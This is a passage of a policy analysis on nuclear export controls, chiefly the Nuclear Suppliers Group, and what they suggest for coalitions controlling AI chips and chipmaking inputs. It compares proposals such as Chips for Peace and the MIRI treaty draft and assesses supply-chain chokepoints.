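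The rules are stricter for plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because these plants can also make material for a bomb. Buyers must belong to the NPT, comply with it fully, and have effective export controls.

Part 2 covers dual-use items. Members try to list only goods that are significant for weapons and practical to control, and they describe each one narrowly. In 2025, for instance, they changed the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. Since 2004 the guidelines have included a "catch-all" provision that lets a government block exports of an unlisted item that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

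When a government refuses to license a dual-use item, it notifies the other members, which should not approve the same sale without first consulting it. This rule protects the firm that lost the order, since a foreign competitor cannot immediately take it. However, members may still approve the sale after consulting, so the rule is weaker than a veto.

All members must agree to any change in the guidelines, but the Group "does not take collective decisions on licence applications", according to its history in the IAEA circular. COCOM required unanimity for both. Leaving licences to national governments makes the NSG much less intrusive, which may help explain how it can include so many countries. This also lets each government interpret the rules in its own favour.

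The guidelines are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws. If the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards obligations, members should meet within a month to agree on a response, which may include ending nuclear sales to that country. The guidelines set no penalty for a member that makes a sale it should have refused.

### The treaty bargain and the charge of a cartel

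Developing states have called the Group a cartel since the private London meetings, where the states that sold nuclear technology set conditions without negotiating with their customers. At NPT conferences, countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly cited Article IV and complained of undue restrictions on peaceful nuclear trade.

The complaint has a solid basis in the treaty's text. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), made on behalf of the Group's chair, acknowledges that Article III.2 does not cover technology, such as reactor designs, or dual-use equipment. The NSG restricts both. A country that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 in return for the fullest possible exchange has since seen suppliers add conditions, while the five nuclear powers still have their arsenals. The guidelines also encourage countries to buy fuel services on the international market, which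 a government that wants to enrich its own uranium may see as advice to stay dependent.

Members reply that they do not behave like a cartel in the economic sense. They do not set quotas or prices, and most of them import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as everyone else. They say they have refused few requests from NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The Group gives no figures for this, and its account leaves out sales that nobody proposed because a refusal seemed certain.

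The Group's membership has also changed and now includes Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. All three had enrichment programmes outside full safeguards in the 1980s, and each has held the chair since 2022. In 1995 the NPT parties agreed that full-scope safeguards should be a condition of new supply, and in 2010 they encouraged states to use multilateral guidelines such as the Group's when writing their own export laws. These decisions gave the suppliers' main condition a legitimacy it lacked when a few exporters drew up the first rules in London, but they did not settle the argument over enrichment, where the buyer's right conflicts most directly with the seller's caution.

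### India's exemption and China's reactors for Pakistan

The most damaging exception concerned India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still refused to join the NPT. Under the 1992 rule it could not buy foreign reactors, but suppliers could still sell it items essential to the safe operation of existing plants and honour agreements that predated the rule. Russia used the safety exception in 2001 to ship uranium fuel to India's Tarapur power station, although most other members objected.

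In July 2005 the United States and India announced they would cooperate on civilian nuclear power. The United States then asked the NSG to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards condition. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other members resisted, but in September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Group agreed by consensus. India kept its weapons and the plants that supplied them, but promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its halt to nuclear testing and follow the Group's guidelines.

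Supporters argued that the exemption brought more of India's reactors under inspection than decades of denying it nuclear trade had, and that India had not sold weapons technology to others. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that countries which had given up weapons to qualify for nuclear trade now saw India qualify without doing so. The inspections were a gain, but the exemption weakened the Group's main answer to the charge of favouritism, which was that the same conditions applied to every buyer.

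China joined the NSG in 2004, when it was already building reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. It later agreed to build two more there and two much larger ones near Karachi. China said that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered the sales. American officials disagreed, saying that when China joined, it had disclosed only the work already under way and no further reactors.

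The dispute is about a clause that exempts agreements and contracts made before the supplier adopted the rule. Its wording leaves open whether it covers only reactors already on order or anything that a broad older agreement might allow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still contained the clause. The reactors China supplied to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan had not accepted the condition imposed on almost everyone else. Other members could protest but not penalise China, and their appeals to principle were less convincing after the Indian exemption.

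Later entries in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) record that India and Pakistan each told the agency in May 2016 that they would follow the NSG's guidelines. Both countries also applied for membership, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes their rejection to their being outside the NPT. Admission requires consensus, and China was the most prominent opponent of admitting India before the Group had agreed on criteria for all countries outside the NPT.

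The Center reports that India said it wanted membership to get nuclear materials for its power programme. It could already buy these under the 2008 exemption. Membership would also let India help shape future rules and block Pakistan's admission. By vetoing India's admission, China could be defending the treaty, its ally Pakistan or both, and it does not have to say how much each matters. In a coalition that includes rivals, requiring consensus protects the rules from hasty change but also lets a member use admission as a bargaining tool in an unrelated dispute.

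### The A. Q. Khan network

The NSG assumed that a few industrial countries made the important equipment and that their governments could watch the firms involved. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how to evade controls based on these assumptions. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm, where he had access to designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs home and built a purchasing network to supply Pakistan's weapons programme. European firms sold the network many of the parts, often as individual components that looked harmless or fell just outside the controls.

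The network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and traders shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying some of these parts, and Khan publicly confessed the following February.

Members adopted the catch-all provision in 2004, and a year later they began considering whether the buyer's country had effective export controls when deciding on a sale. The UN Security Council also required every state to control sensitive exports, whether or not it made nuclear equipment. This was necessary because a workshop in a non-member country could turn uncontrolled metal and machine tools into controlled parts. The guidelines had long warned against evasion through the sale of components, yet the 2016 version in the IAEA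 circular still committed governments to "seek a workable definition for component parts". An AI coalition would have similar difficulty with spare parts for chipmaking machines.

### Whether supply controls slowed weapons programmes

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could probably build them, but this is poor evidence that export controls work, because most governments never tried. Some wanted to keep an alliance with a nuclear power, some faced American threats to withdraw protection, and many saw no use for a bomb. Researchers therefore look mainly at the countries that did try and ask whether denying them technology made a difference.

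Lisa Langdon Koch (2019), in *Frustration and Delay*, argues that the export controls worked, chiefly by slowing nuclear programmes. Governments that could not buy what they needed had to make it themselves, use less suitable technology or rely on covert suppliers. Her argument holds even if the controls stopped no one, because delay gives diplomats more time to negotiate and a new government more time to reconsider.

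Suppliers slowed Pakistan's efforts to make plutonium for weapons but did not stop it from enriching uranium for them. In 1978 France, under American pressure, withdrew from a contract to build a plant in Pakistan that would have extracted plutonium. Pakistan did not start its first reactor dedicated to making plutonium for weapons until 1998. By then it had long been making highly enriched uranium with Khan's centrifuges.

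Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is much more sceptical. Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that most had developed the machines without much foreign help. Basic centrifuges do not need the most advanced materials or machine tools, and small teams have built them. In his view, controls on advanced parts may slow countries that want efficient machines without stopping those that will accept simpler ones. He concludes that policy should pay more attention to why governments want weapons.

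Not every country had the engineers to do this. Libya had money, as well as designs and crates of parts from Khan's network, but never got an enrichment plant running. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 and announced only in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a working cascade. War, politics and a negotiated suspension also slowed Iran, so the delay cannot be attributed entirely to export controls.

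Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, calculated that successful weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later. The change coincides roughly with the start of supply controls, but Hymans mostly blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and managed them badly. As with the Soviet lag under COCOM, it is hard to separate the effects of bad management from those of supply controls, and too few projects begun after 1970 have succeeded for a statistical comparison to separate them.

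Koch and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that a capable and determined government can get past the controls. The evidence that controls cause delay is strongest where a country lacked engineers or depended on a complete foreign plant, and weakest where it could settle for an older design. A supplier can't estimate from either result how many years the delay would last. A coalition that copied the NSG because it believed the NSG had worked would be relying on an effect that nobody has measured well.

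### The dispute over the AI analogy

The leaders of several AI companies have proposed an IAEA for AI, and some researchers want export rules like the NSG's. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. It calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" and argues that a cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

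*Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They note that the IAEA deals with medicine, farming and law enforcement as well as power and weapons. Computing is also physical, because it needs chips, energy and buildings, and US chip controls already resemble some controls on nuclear equipment. Backovsky and Bryson accept that the two technologies differ but consider the IAEA's organisation a more important lesson. The agency combines technical skill with enough independence to contradict its most powerful member, as its director did in 2003 when he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

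Their point about civilian uses is correct, but supplier states can separate civilian from weapons uses by type of equipment much more easily for nuclear technology than for AI chips. A hospital can use radioactive material without owning an enrichment plant, so the trigger list can cover the plant without restricting the hospital. The list also exempts gram quantities of fissionable material used in sensors. A hospital's AI system, however, may run on the same chips as a weapons laboratory's. Supplier states can still exempt small chip orders, as US rules have done.

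Inspectors can also judge weapons potential from the quantity and enrichment of nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, weapons generally need about 90%, and the NSG asks buyers of enrichment plants to stay at or below 20%. Inspectors can count chips too, but the number needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve, and a count does not reveal what the chips are for. Inspectors would need information about what the chips are computing, which is much more intrusive than weighing a fuel rod. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the file can copy it. The NSG's technology controls exclude information already in the public domain, and an AI regime with the same exclusion would leave published methods and open-weight models uncontrolled.

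The claim that AI lacks a scarce input is weaker. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a handful of firms dominate advanced chips and the machines that make them, but it expects competitors to catch up and cites smuggling as evidence that the controls leak. Nuclear supply controls leaked too, and if Kemp is right about centrifuges, bomb-grade uranium was never as hard to obtain as the analogy's critics suppose, since many countries have natural uranium and a competent team can build the machines to enrich it. The best chipmaking equipment may currently be harder to reproduce than a simple centrifuge. Scarcity that lasts ten years is still useful for delaying access, though it would be a poor basis for denying access permanently.

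A nuclear regime fails badly when one more country builds its first crude weapon. A coalition concerned with AI rivalry can still gain something by leaving a competitor with fewer or slower systems. A coalition worried about catastrophe gains less from a partial shortage, because a single dangerous enough model may be enough to cause disaster, so the nuclear comparison fits its aim better. The AI Frontiers article accepts that superintelligence might create a threshold similar to a first nuclear weapon but treats the idea as unproven.

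Some of the NSG's working methods would suit AI chips even if chips are nothing like plutonium. Governments could notify one another when they refuse a chip sale, and consult before approving an order that another government has refused. They could also specify exactly which old contracts a new rule exempts, which the NSG did not do. However, they would have to revise their lists faster than the NSG does. The NSG updates its lists once a year and sends the changes to the IAEA for publication every three years, and each member chooses whether to follow the update date or the publication date (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). A three-year lag could cover more than one generation of AI chips.

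The NPT would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Suppliers that demanded safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities were mostly asking for inspections that NPT parties had already accepted, and an agency already had inspectors to carry them out. About 190 states have joined the treaty. No comparable treaty commits governments to forgo frontier AI or submit their data centres to international inspection, so an AI coalition that imposed similar conditions would be asking buyers to accept both the restraint and the inspections as a condition of buying chips.

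## Choosing the aim and form of an AI coalition: the main proposals

An AI coalition has no treaty like the NPT to build on, so its designers have to decide its purpose and whom to invite. Researchers published several detailed designs between 2023 and 2025. Most would reward members with access to AI chips and penalize countries that stay out by cutting off their supply. The designs differ on whether members should keep building more capable AI and whether China should be a member.

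### Chips in exchange for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted civilian nuclear technology under international rules. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. They would meet the third commitment through better security for model weights and through export controls on chips and large-scale cloud computing.

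Each commitment is supposed to make the others easier to accept. Benefit-sharing compensates members for the cost of regulating, and export controls stop non-members from using laxer rules to attract developers. The regulation would be narrow enough that most companies that use AI would notice no difference. Developers would test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone engineer a pathogen, and the agreement would not cover models without such capabilities.

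In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) also propose threatening outsiders with the loss of export markets. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to license large data centres, AI firms that use a lot of compute, and any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips.

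Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each country's oversight of its airlines but does not punish countries that do it badly. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to reach large markets has a commercial reason to comply.

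Software is harder to stop than a plane, and Trager and colleagues concede that trade controls would have to evolve to handle AI products. The import rule could also be very hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether the engineers who designed a car used a model from an uncertified country.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes that national regulators oversee frontier developers and that an International AI Agency check whether each country's regulation meets common standards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that changed its rules could apply again. The agreement would need the active help of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South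 Korea.

Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the chip trade could continue as before. But the small share is a poor guide to how much an excluded country would lose, because frontier training depends on these chips. The plan also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on more compute. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found far cheaper methods or could spread training across many small sites.

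Rich countries may wonder what they would gain from such a bargain. A Harvard law student who supports O'Keefe's plan asks, in JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* (2025), why the United States would share its most advanced AI with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against America. O'Keefe answers that a generous offer would compete with Chinese development aid, but he also worries that a member could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. He has no solution to this problem and says the plan's viability may depend on finding one.

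### Halting frontier training

Two other proposals would stop members as well as outsiders from building more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out the terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

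They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, according to Belfield, or about 20 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site. People could continue to use existing models.

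Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, which would soon undermine a fixed limit. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched in about 4.2 years with 10²² FLOP (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and nobody checks training runs below that level.

The draft deals with this by banning research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Officials could also lower the thresholds. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI undetected.

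*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt large training runs. Governments would cap chip production, keep a registry of who owns each advanced chip, and limit how many chips a buyer could import. Some chips would stop working without a valid licence. A Global AI Oversight Council would decide which chips to control and which buyers to trust, and national agencies would issue the export licences.

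Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware is not ready and that they cannot assume governments will want what they propose. They argue that voluntary measures will not be enough but see them as useful early steps towards a binding treaty, and they model their export controls on the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement. They leave open whether the G7, the OECD or the United Nations should convene the council. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the choice of host would strongly affect whether it took part.

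| Proposal | Members | What members owe | What outsiders lose | How an outsider gets in | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | US and democratic allies at the core, open to most states | Frontier safety rules, benefit-sharing, export controls | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models | Accept all three commitments | Expulsion and loss of AI hardware and software |
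| Trager and colleagues | Possibly a small group at first, then any state | Licensing of developers and data centres | Markets for AI products, and possibly chips | Earn a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| Belfield (Secure Chips Agreement) | US and allied chip suppliers at first | Frontier regulation and chip tracking | Large quantities of advanced chips | Satisfy the international agency | No chip imports until it complies |
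| Scher and colleagues | US and China in the lead, with as many others as possible | Limits on training and research, monitored chips | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Join and accept monitoring | Surrender of hardware, sanctions, possibly force |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Undecided, with chip-producing states essential | Limits on chip production and sales, a chip registry | Chips beyond an approved quantity | Qualify as a trusted buyer | Fines, lost licences, sanctions |

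### An allied project to keep the lead

Belfield's fourth institution would build frontier AI itself. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would pool their money to train the largest models at heavily guarded sites. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's contribution determined how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. He thought the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars if past trends continued, which is one reason to share the cost.

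Belfield ranks the allied project against a project run by one Western government and leaving frontier AI to private companies. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It comes second to the national project for security, because more people and governments would have access. It comes last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

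Part of the safety argument is that a project with a clear lead has less reason to rush. Competing companies may skip tests because a rival is about to release something better, and merging their largest training runs would remove some of that pressure. Allies can also bring chips, energy, talent and money that a national project would lack.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more openly strategic case for a lead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply chain and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the economic benefits with a growing number of countries. Eventually its adversaries would do better by accepting its terms than by competing. Scher and colleagues cite the essay as an example of racing ahead while slowing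 opponents.

This strategy is plausible only if the coalition gets far enough ahead and its opponents believe the offer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls might lengthen that lead, but the coalition would still have to spend the extra time on safety rather than on getting further ahead.

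The pursuit of military superiority also gives the opponent a reason to hurry. Belfield recognises that other states might respond to a national project by racing or threatening conflict. He expects an allied project to provoke them less, because several governments would share control and could signal peaceful intentions more convincingly. But China might see little difference if all of those governments were American allies. Belfield's ranking does not resolve this, because he compares the allied project only with other Western ones. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and the technology's military value.

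### Who decides, and what happens to a member that cheats

COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no fixed penalty for a member that broke the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest making the penalty automatic. Each country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply to any member that lost its certificate, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law.

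Countries might be more reluctant to join on these terms. If a large market left and stopped requiring certificates, exporters elsewhere would have less reason to want one, and other governments might leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few departures could set off such a cascade.

Under *Chips for Peace*, an international body would set standards and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and violators would risk expulsion. O'Keefe expects powerful members such as the United States to use their intelligence and police agencies to find violations, but he wants procedures that restrain those members from acting alone. It is hard to see how the others could expel the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. O'Keefe admits that governments may go easy on their national champions, and that regulating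 government-run AI projects would be even harder. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their scheme.

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that appoints the head of the technical staff and can veto the staff's decisions. The council must agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence to check on the other.

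*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority could approve an inspection, so no country could veto one. However, the United States and China may not want to join a body that can outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites, and the treaty would achieve little without them.

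The MIRI draft goes furthest against countries that refuse to sign. Members would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on its AI hardware. An attacking government would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might well retaliate.

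Scher and colleagues think it is safer to spell out the threat than to leave it implicit, because clear rules deter violations and make the use of force harder to abuse. They acknowledge other drawbacks: members would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could misuse its new powers to monitor researchers. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all of this. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller will probably find the drawbacks much too great.

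### A club against a rival, or a regime that includes it

A coalition of American allies could start sooner than a regime that includes China. The allies already cooperate on chip controls, and O'Keefe puts the share of the chip supply chain's value held by the United States and its democratic partners at more than 90%. They would not have to agree with China on what counts as dangerous or let Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

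The drawback is that China would have little reason to follow the club's rules. Belfield answers the charge that his Secure Chips Agreement is hostile by pointing out that it offers a restricted country a way to regain access, whereas the US controls of the time cut off all advanced chips. But he also expects the agency that judges compliance to consist of US allies, without China. If only members can win its approval, China could adopt every safety rule and still not qualify. The agreement needs a procedure for judging non-members to give China a real way to regain access.

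China criticised the club approach in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, opposing both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. As the main target of chip controls, China would naturally object, but its complaint has some force because good conduct would not get it into such a club. China does accept international technical standards in other fields. Trager and colleagues note that it recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

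Aviation is an easier case, however, because the major powers all want planes not to crash. Trager and colleagues doubt that these powers' interests in AI match as closely. A government might welcome limits on AI-designed weapons that terrorists could use and still hope to build the most capable models before its rivals do. It might also use an inspection to learn how a foreign company trains its systems. This is one reason Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies to national regulators, although China and the United States would then have to trust each other's regulators.

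Past arms control suggests that inspectors gain access slowly. Belfield notes that the IAEA took about 13 years to settle its model inspection agreement, and that Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory held up arms control for much of the Cold War. The first nuclear arms agreements between the superpowers relied on satellites and other intelligence that neither side needed the other's permission to use. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until reliable monitoring devices exist. Two governments that suspect each other of espionage would find such access very hard to accept.

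A small coalition could later become a broad one. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary and letting others join, partly because the prospect of a small club may persuade more countries to negotiate a broad agreement. O'Keefe thinks his coalition might at first look like a new COCOM. He leaves open whether only democracies should belong, but warns that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China joined. The law student writing in JOLT Digest would invite countries that could one day become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded, because excluding them could lead them to form a rival bloc.

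This plan has a timing problem. An offer of chips is most valuable to China while it cannot make enough good ones of its own, but that is also when the allies have the largest lead and are least willing to share it. By the time they are willing to deal, they may have less to offer. A club that intends to admit a rival later would do better to publish achievable conditions from the start, and to let someone other than the rival's opponents judge whether it has met them. These provisions are probably necessary for a club formed for safety, though not for one that only wants to delay China's AI.

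### What governments have adopted

Governments have gone furthest in carrying out the restrictive parts of these plans. The allied chip controls and the Pax Silica accord resemble O'Keefe's third commitment. The unenforced US rule of January 2025 came closest to offering chips in exchange for safety and security measures.

Regulation has advanced less evenly. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that need extra scrutiny, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can revise it without full approval from the European Parliament. In the United States, an executive order under President Biden set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked the order in 2025. Several allied governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, and Belfield sees their network as a possible start for his international agency. Neither the AI Act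 nor the network entitles a country to buy chips in return for regulating its developers well.

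## Choosing which inputs to control and which states must join

A coalition can refuse access, or bargain over it, only if its members control something outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that many global economic networks grow unevenly, leaving a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can gather information about what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can also shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested these ideas on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. They add that a government needs suitable domestic institutions, as well as a hub on its territory, to use this power.

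*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, restates the idea in a strict form. It argues that a critical flow has a chokepoint if it runs through one foreign-controlled channel, but not if buyers can use several. Most AI inputs have more than one supplier, so few would pass this test. The purpose of a coalition is to create a chokepoint where no single state has one. If an input has three suppliers and their governments act together, a buyer is no better off than with one supplier.

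### A test for a chokepoint

An input is a chokepoint if the restricted state needs it, very few suppliers make it, and developing a replacement would take years. Before controlling it, a coalition should also ask whether it could detect forbidden sales and how much a ban would harm people who use the input for ordinary purposes.

The inputs a coalition must control and the states it must include depend on what it wants to prevent. A country can run existing models on older chips but may need thousands of new ones to train a leading model. The time needed to find or build a replacement matters only relative to the lead the coalition wants.

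Members of Congress have proposed a narrower test in the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a type of machine could count as a chokepoint if officials find that neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Requiring high volume makes sense, because a working prototype does not end a country's need for imports. However, the bill does not require officials to assess harm to civilian users, a serious omission for machines that also make chips for cars.

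### Eight inputs compared

The percentages in this table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint on concentration in the AI supply chain. The last four columns are rough judgements.

| Input | Main suppliers and share | Necessity | Time to replace | Detecting a sale | Civilian harm from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | High, though DUV can partly substitute | Many years | Easy | Moderate |
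| Immersion DUV tools | ASML (most), Nikon (Japan) | High for a state without EUV | Years | Easy | High |
| Servicing and parts | Toolmakers and their suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, the US and Germany | High while fabs use foreign machines | Uncertain | Moderate for engineers, hard for small parts | High |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US), 74% together | High | Years for the best tools | Hard | High |
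| Leading-edge fabrication | Mainly TSMC, with 92% in Taiwan; also Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) | High | Years | Moderate | Low if limited to AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US), 100% together | High for leading AI chips | Years | Hard after the first sale | Low |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia (US), 86% | High | Short for weaker chips, years for the best | Hard after the first sale | Moderate |
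| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US), 63% together | Low for a state with its own data centres | Short | Moderate | High without an exemption for small users |

Akimitsu presents these shares as 2025 market figures but cites a 2021 study for Taiwan's 92%, so that number may be out of date. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, and a company's share of that revenue may differ from its share of AI chips.

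The AI supply chain is still unusually concentrated. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield reports that many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. An AI coalition could therefore be much smaller than the 48-member Group. But some steps have more suppliers. Akimitsu reports that five firms share 70% of the market for chip-factory equipment and five share 90% of the market for silicon wafers. Having few suppliers also does not prove that newcomers would fail, since buyers may have had no reason to look for another supplier until they lost access.

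Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market, scores 8,100. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, design software 2,030 and cloud services 1,410. Because a coalition consists of states, the suppliers' nationalities also matter. With the leading memory firm at 57%, the score implies that the other two have about 21.5% each. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so Seoul has authority over the suppliers of nearly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

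#### Lithography and its upkeep

EUV machines are an attractive input to control because only ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has barred their sale to China since 2019. Chinese manufacturers have still made AI chips with immersion DUV machines, by exposing each wafer several times. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory must process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. The extra exposures also add to the cost, and one analyst believes the Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. The EUV ban has therefore made advanced chips more expensive for China and may have capped their quality, but it has not stopped their production.

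This makes immersion DUV the more important chokepoint for China today, but restricting it would also do more harm. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines it could not expand that production, and Hindustan Times expects supplies of these chips and of older memory chips to tighten. A ban would also come late, since by one estimate Chinese factories already have at least 340 of the machines.

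Restricting servicing is the only control that could still affect those 340 machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, because they need constant attention from the engineers who build them. Critics cited in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reply that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them. A lithography specialist quoted under a pseudonym by Hindustan Times expects a Chinese toolmaker to hire ASML's local staff and use data from the machines. Both outcomes are possible, and either way the coalition could lose information about these factories, since visiting engineers learn a good deal about how customers use their machines.

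The House bill would also have officials consider individual parts as chokepoints, including light sources, optics, lasers, and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. A part can be harder to replace than the machine around it. It is also smaller and therefore easier to smuggle.

#### Memory, chips, software and cloud capacity

Controls on high-bandwidth memory cause little civilian harm because nearly all of it goes to AI chip designers, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Finished AI chips have more varied users and are hard to police because traders can resell them long after the first sale. Design software is even harder to police because a customer that is cut off can keep using the copy it has, although it loses updates and support for new factory processes.

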